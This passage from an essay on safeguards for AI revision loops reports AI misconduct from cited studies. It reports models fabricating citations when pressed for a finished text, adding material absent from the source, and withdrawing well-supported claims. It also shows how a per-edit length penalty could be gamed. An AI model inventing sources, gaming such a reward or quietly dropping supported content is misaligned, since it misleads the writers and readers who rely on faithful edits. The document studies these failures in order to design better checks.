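Limiting the size of each edit doesn't limit the total. Parkar, Marimuthu and colleagues (2026), in *RLDE*, trained an editor by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a numerical reward. At each step it can leave a sentence alone, or insert, delete or replace a few words. The reward covers readability, grammar and how predictable the text is to a small language model. Readability is the Flesch Reading Ease score:

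206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word).

Deleting a word of average length from a sentence raises this score by about one point, regardless of the word's meaning, so the researchers added penalties for losing meaning and for shortening the text. The table shows the results without the meaning penalty.

| Reward | Gain in readability | Similarity to the original | Length compared with the original |
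|---|---|---|---|
| Without the meaning penalty | +14.2 | 0.62 | 55% |
| Full reward | +10.1 | 0.93 | 97% |

The more destructive editor had the better readability score. The similarity score compares embeddings, which can miss a reversed claim, and the editor trained with the full reward was trained on that same score. Human ratings are better evidence. Three annotators gave this editor 4.9 out of 5 for preserving meaning, compared with 4.5 for a 2023 version of GPT-4, though they rated GPT-4's edits slightly higher overall.

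The penalties compare each paragraph only with the version just before the edit, and the length penalty applies only if an edit leaves less than 80% of that version. Five edits that each kept exactly 80% would avoid the length penalty but leave only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the original paragraph. The trained editor didn't do this, but the length rule allows it. Comparing each edit's length with that of the original paragraph would prevent it.

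### Comparing every version with the source

Image editing offers a convenient analogy because software can detect exactly which parts of a picture have changed. *ConserveEdit* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that an image model asked to change one object often altered the rest of the picture, and that feeding each result back in for another edit made this worse. The paper's system decides at the start which region may change and keeps every pixel outside it identical to the source. After each edit, it also compares protected content, such as faces and lettering, with the original, and returns to the last accepted version if the new one fails.

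A fixed reference keeps the total drift within a set limit, however many rounds follow, as does a reviewer who checks each draft against the source. In a simulation, drift grew when the system used the current image as its reference and edits could affect the whole picture. When the system confined edits to a marked region, the choice of reference made no visible difference. Limiting where edits can occur can therefore prevent some of the drift that a fixed reference would prevent.

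The analogy with picture editing fails for prose because a first draft may already contradict the notes behind it. An edited picture can be judged against the original, but a text editor has to check against the notes.

Correcting one sentence can make it contradict others that were left unchanged. RARR correctly changed the number of fingers on Homer Simpson's hand from five to four, but left the next sentences saying that he needs only one hand to count to five. When a loop makes local edits, someone still needs to read the surrounding argument.

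Anchoring also takes time, because a person or model has to consult the source in every round. A few relevant passages may be enough to check claims, but finding omissions requires reading the whole source.

### Refusing a revision that fails

A loop needs a rule for what to do with the result of the comparison. The safest simple rule treats fidelity as a condition and uses fluency only to choose among versions that meet it:

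accept the revision if its difference in meaning from the source is within a set limit and it reads better than the current version.

In the earlier example, where the judge gave fluency too much weight, requiring a fidelity score of at least 8 would have ruled out the first revision.

Jiang and colleagues compared separate tests with a single weighted score on 90 pictures that had a face or lettering near the region to be edited. With automatically drawn regions, both methods protected nearly all of these details. But the weighted score left the picture unedited in 68% of cases, compared with 32% for the separate tests. The separate tests identified which face or word had changed, so the system could shrink the region and try again. When people drew the regions, the two methods did about equally well. Each edit could take up to eight calls to the image model.

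As a further safeguard, *CRAFTER* (2026), which generates scientific figures, keeps the best-scoring version so far and goes back to it if a later round scores worse. The same rule would suit a text if the best version is chosen only from those that passed the fidelity check. Otherwise the loop may keep the version that its judge overrated most.

The most detailed recent check for prose comes from a study with a different purpose. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*, needed rewrites of conference papers that changed only the presentation. They had GPT-6-Luna rewrite single paragraphs to sound more convincing while keeping every fact, number and hedge. Each rewrite then had to pass two checks:

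1. A program compares the numbers, equations, citations, cross-references, headings and tables in the two versions.
2. GPT-6.1-Sol reads the original and the rewrite. It rejects any change to a hedge, the scope of a claim or its attribution, and any aim that has become an achievement.

Of 4,712 rewrites, 90.9% passed the first check by keeping every protected item, but only 70.5% also passed the second check, for meaning and coherence. In a pilot, none of 28 rewrites of whole papers passed, which is a good reason to check one paragraph at a time.

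One of the researchers audited 20 approved paragraphs without seeing the checker's verdicts and found all of them valid, though with a sample this small, the true error rate could be as high as about 14%. The checker rejected all 20 errors that the researchers had planted. But when Claude Opus 5.5 rechecked 1,002 items that the checker had passed, including some deletions, it flagged 30, and the researcher agreed that 13 were invalid. A second model therefore catches some of the errors that the first one misses, but it requires another call. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) requires two models to accept a patch before it replaces the original text.

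Yang and Wang's check compares a rewrite with the manuscript, not with the data, so it would preserve a wrong number that was already in the manuscript.

Their main result is a reason for caution about gates that use less compute. A fast classifier and a slower model that both predict which papers a conference will accept ranked existing papers similarly, with a correlation of 0.73, but the correlation was about zero when they ranked rewrites of the same paper. The rewrites changed the scores very little, which makes agreement hard to detect, but a score that works for comparing documents may be useless for choosing between revisions of one.

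### When to stop

An editor can decide when to stop by asking whether anyone can name a fault that needs fixing. This is a better test than asking whether the text could read better, because fluency has no maximum. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) grades a claim by the smallest change that would make it faithful to its evidence.

| Grade | Change needed |
|---|---|
| None | The claim can stay as it is |
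| Append | Add a caveat or exception |
| Revise | Change something material, such as the scope, a comparison or the level of confidence |
| Recast | Narrow or rebalance the overall conclusion |
| Replace | Draw a different conclusion |

A loop could stop when every claim has the grade "None". The instructions tell the grader not to choose "Append" just because another caveat is possible. This matters because a model primed to find faults may start removing good material. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) followed 482 claims through repeated review and revision. GPT models withdrew overstated claims at least twice as often as supported ones, but 37% of the claims they withdrew in the first round were ones a judging model had labelled as supported. In later rounds, Claude added material that wasn't in the original, including citations to work published after the paper.

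Some faults can't be fixed from the source, so the editing loop must leave a visible gap. Jha and colleagues asked models to write literature reviews in which two of the six topics had no supporting paper. When told to use only the supplied papers and to mark gaps, the models marked 88 of 90 unsupported topics. Without those instructions, they marked none, and a quarter of GPT-5.2's citations were invented or had the wrong author or year.

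When told in a follow-up message that the editor would not accept placeholders, GPT-4o mini filled 26 of 36 with citations from outside the supplied papers, some of them invented. GPT-5.2 filled 2 of 24. Repeated requests for a finished text can therefore undo the safeguard of leaving placeholders.

A maximum number of rounds is still useful, if only to control the cost. But the text may still contain errors when the loop reaches that limit, so the loop should return a list of the unresolved ones along with the text.

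### A person who accepts or rejects each change

In *Why You Should Almost Never Use AI to Write Anything Substantive*, Grunewald (2026) opposes letting current models write substantive prose, but thinks it is fine for them to copy-edit a passage or make it clearer as long as a person deliberately accepts or rejects every edit.

Grunewald objects to AI drafting on the grounds that writers find the holes in an argument by putting it into words, and that AI prose is wrong in ways that are hard to notice. For example, in a paragraph about smuggling AI chips, Claude Fable 5 called the chips "compact". Grunewald says smugglers usually move whole servers, which aren't compact, and seldom need to hide them anyway. Someone who wrote the original sentence has already decided what to claim, so they are well placed to notice when a new adjective changes the meaning.

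A reviewer facing a hundred tidy suggestions may stop reading them closely and approve too many, and the earlier evidence on human checking gives little reason for confidence. Reviewers would have many edits to reject, since the annotators who assessed the reinforcement-learning editor judged 22% of GPT-4's edits and 12% of the trained editor's to be unnecessary or harmful.

I think this objection is strong when approval is the only safeguard, but weaker when other checks come first. If software has already flagged the changes that affect a number, a hedge or a whole sentence, the person can focus on those and see the relevant source passage beside each one. Researchers would need to test whether people read the flagged changes more carefully. Approval by someone who didn't write the text and hasn't read the source offers much less protection.

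### The blood-pressure note, edited again

The researcher wrote in a note that the drug may have lowered blood pressure by 4 mmHg in a pilot with 40 patients, and that two patients dropped out. In the clumsy first draft, the reduction was 14 mmHg instead of 4.

This time, a program checks the draft's numbers against the note before any polishing. It finds 40 and 4 in the note but 40 and 14 in the draft, so the writer changes the 14 to 4.

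In the first round, the model suggests three marked changes. It tidies the opening, replaces "may have lowered" with "lowered", and joins the sentence about dropouts to the one before. All three pass the number check. A judge with the note rejects the second because it makes the claim more certain, and the writer accepts the other two:

*In a pilot with 40 patients, the drug may have lowered blood pressure by 4 mmHg, although two patients dropped out.*

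In the second round, the model suggests cutting the last clause. The number check misses this because it looks for digits and "two" is a word. A judge that looks only for unsupported claims also misses it, because the note supports everything left in the sentence. The deletion is found only when someone checks the text for each statement in the note. The writer rejects the cut, and the loop stops because nobody can name another fault.

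| Error | Digits compared with the note | Claims in the text checked against the note | Statements in the note looked for in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 instead of 4 | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| "may" gone | Missed | Caught, if the judge compares certainty | Caught, if the judge compares certainty |
| Dropouts gone | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Wrong figure in the note itself | Missed | Missed | Missed |

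Suppose the true reduction was 1 mmHg and the researcher wrote down 4 by mistake. Every check would then treat 4 as correct. If the writer remembered the right figure and typed 1, the loop would flag it as an error and prompt the writer to change it back to 4. Only the trial's original measurements could show which number was right.
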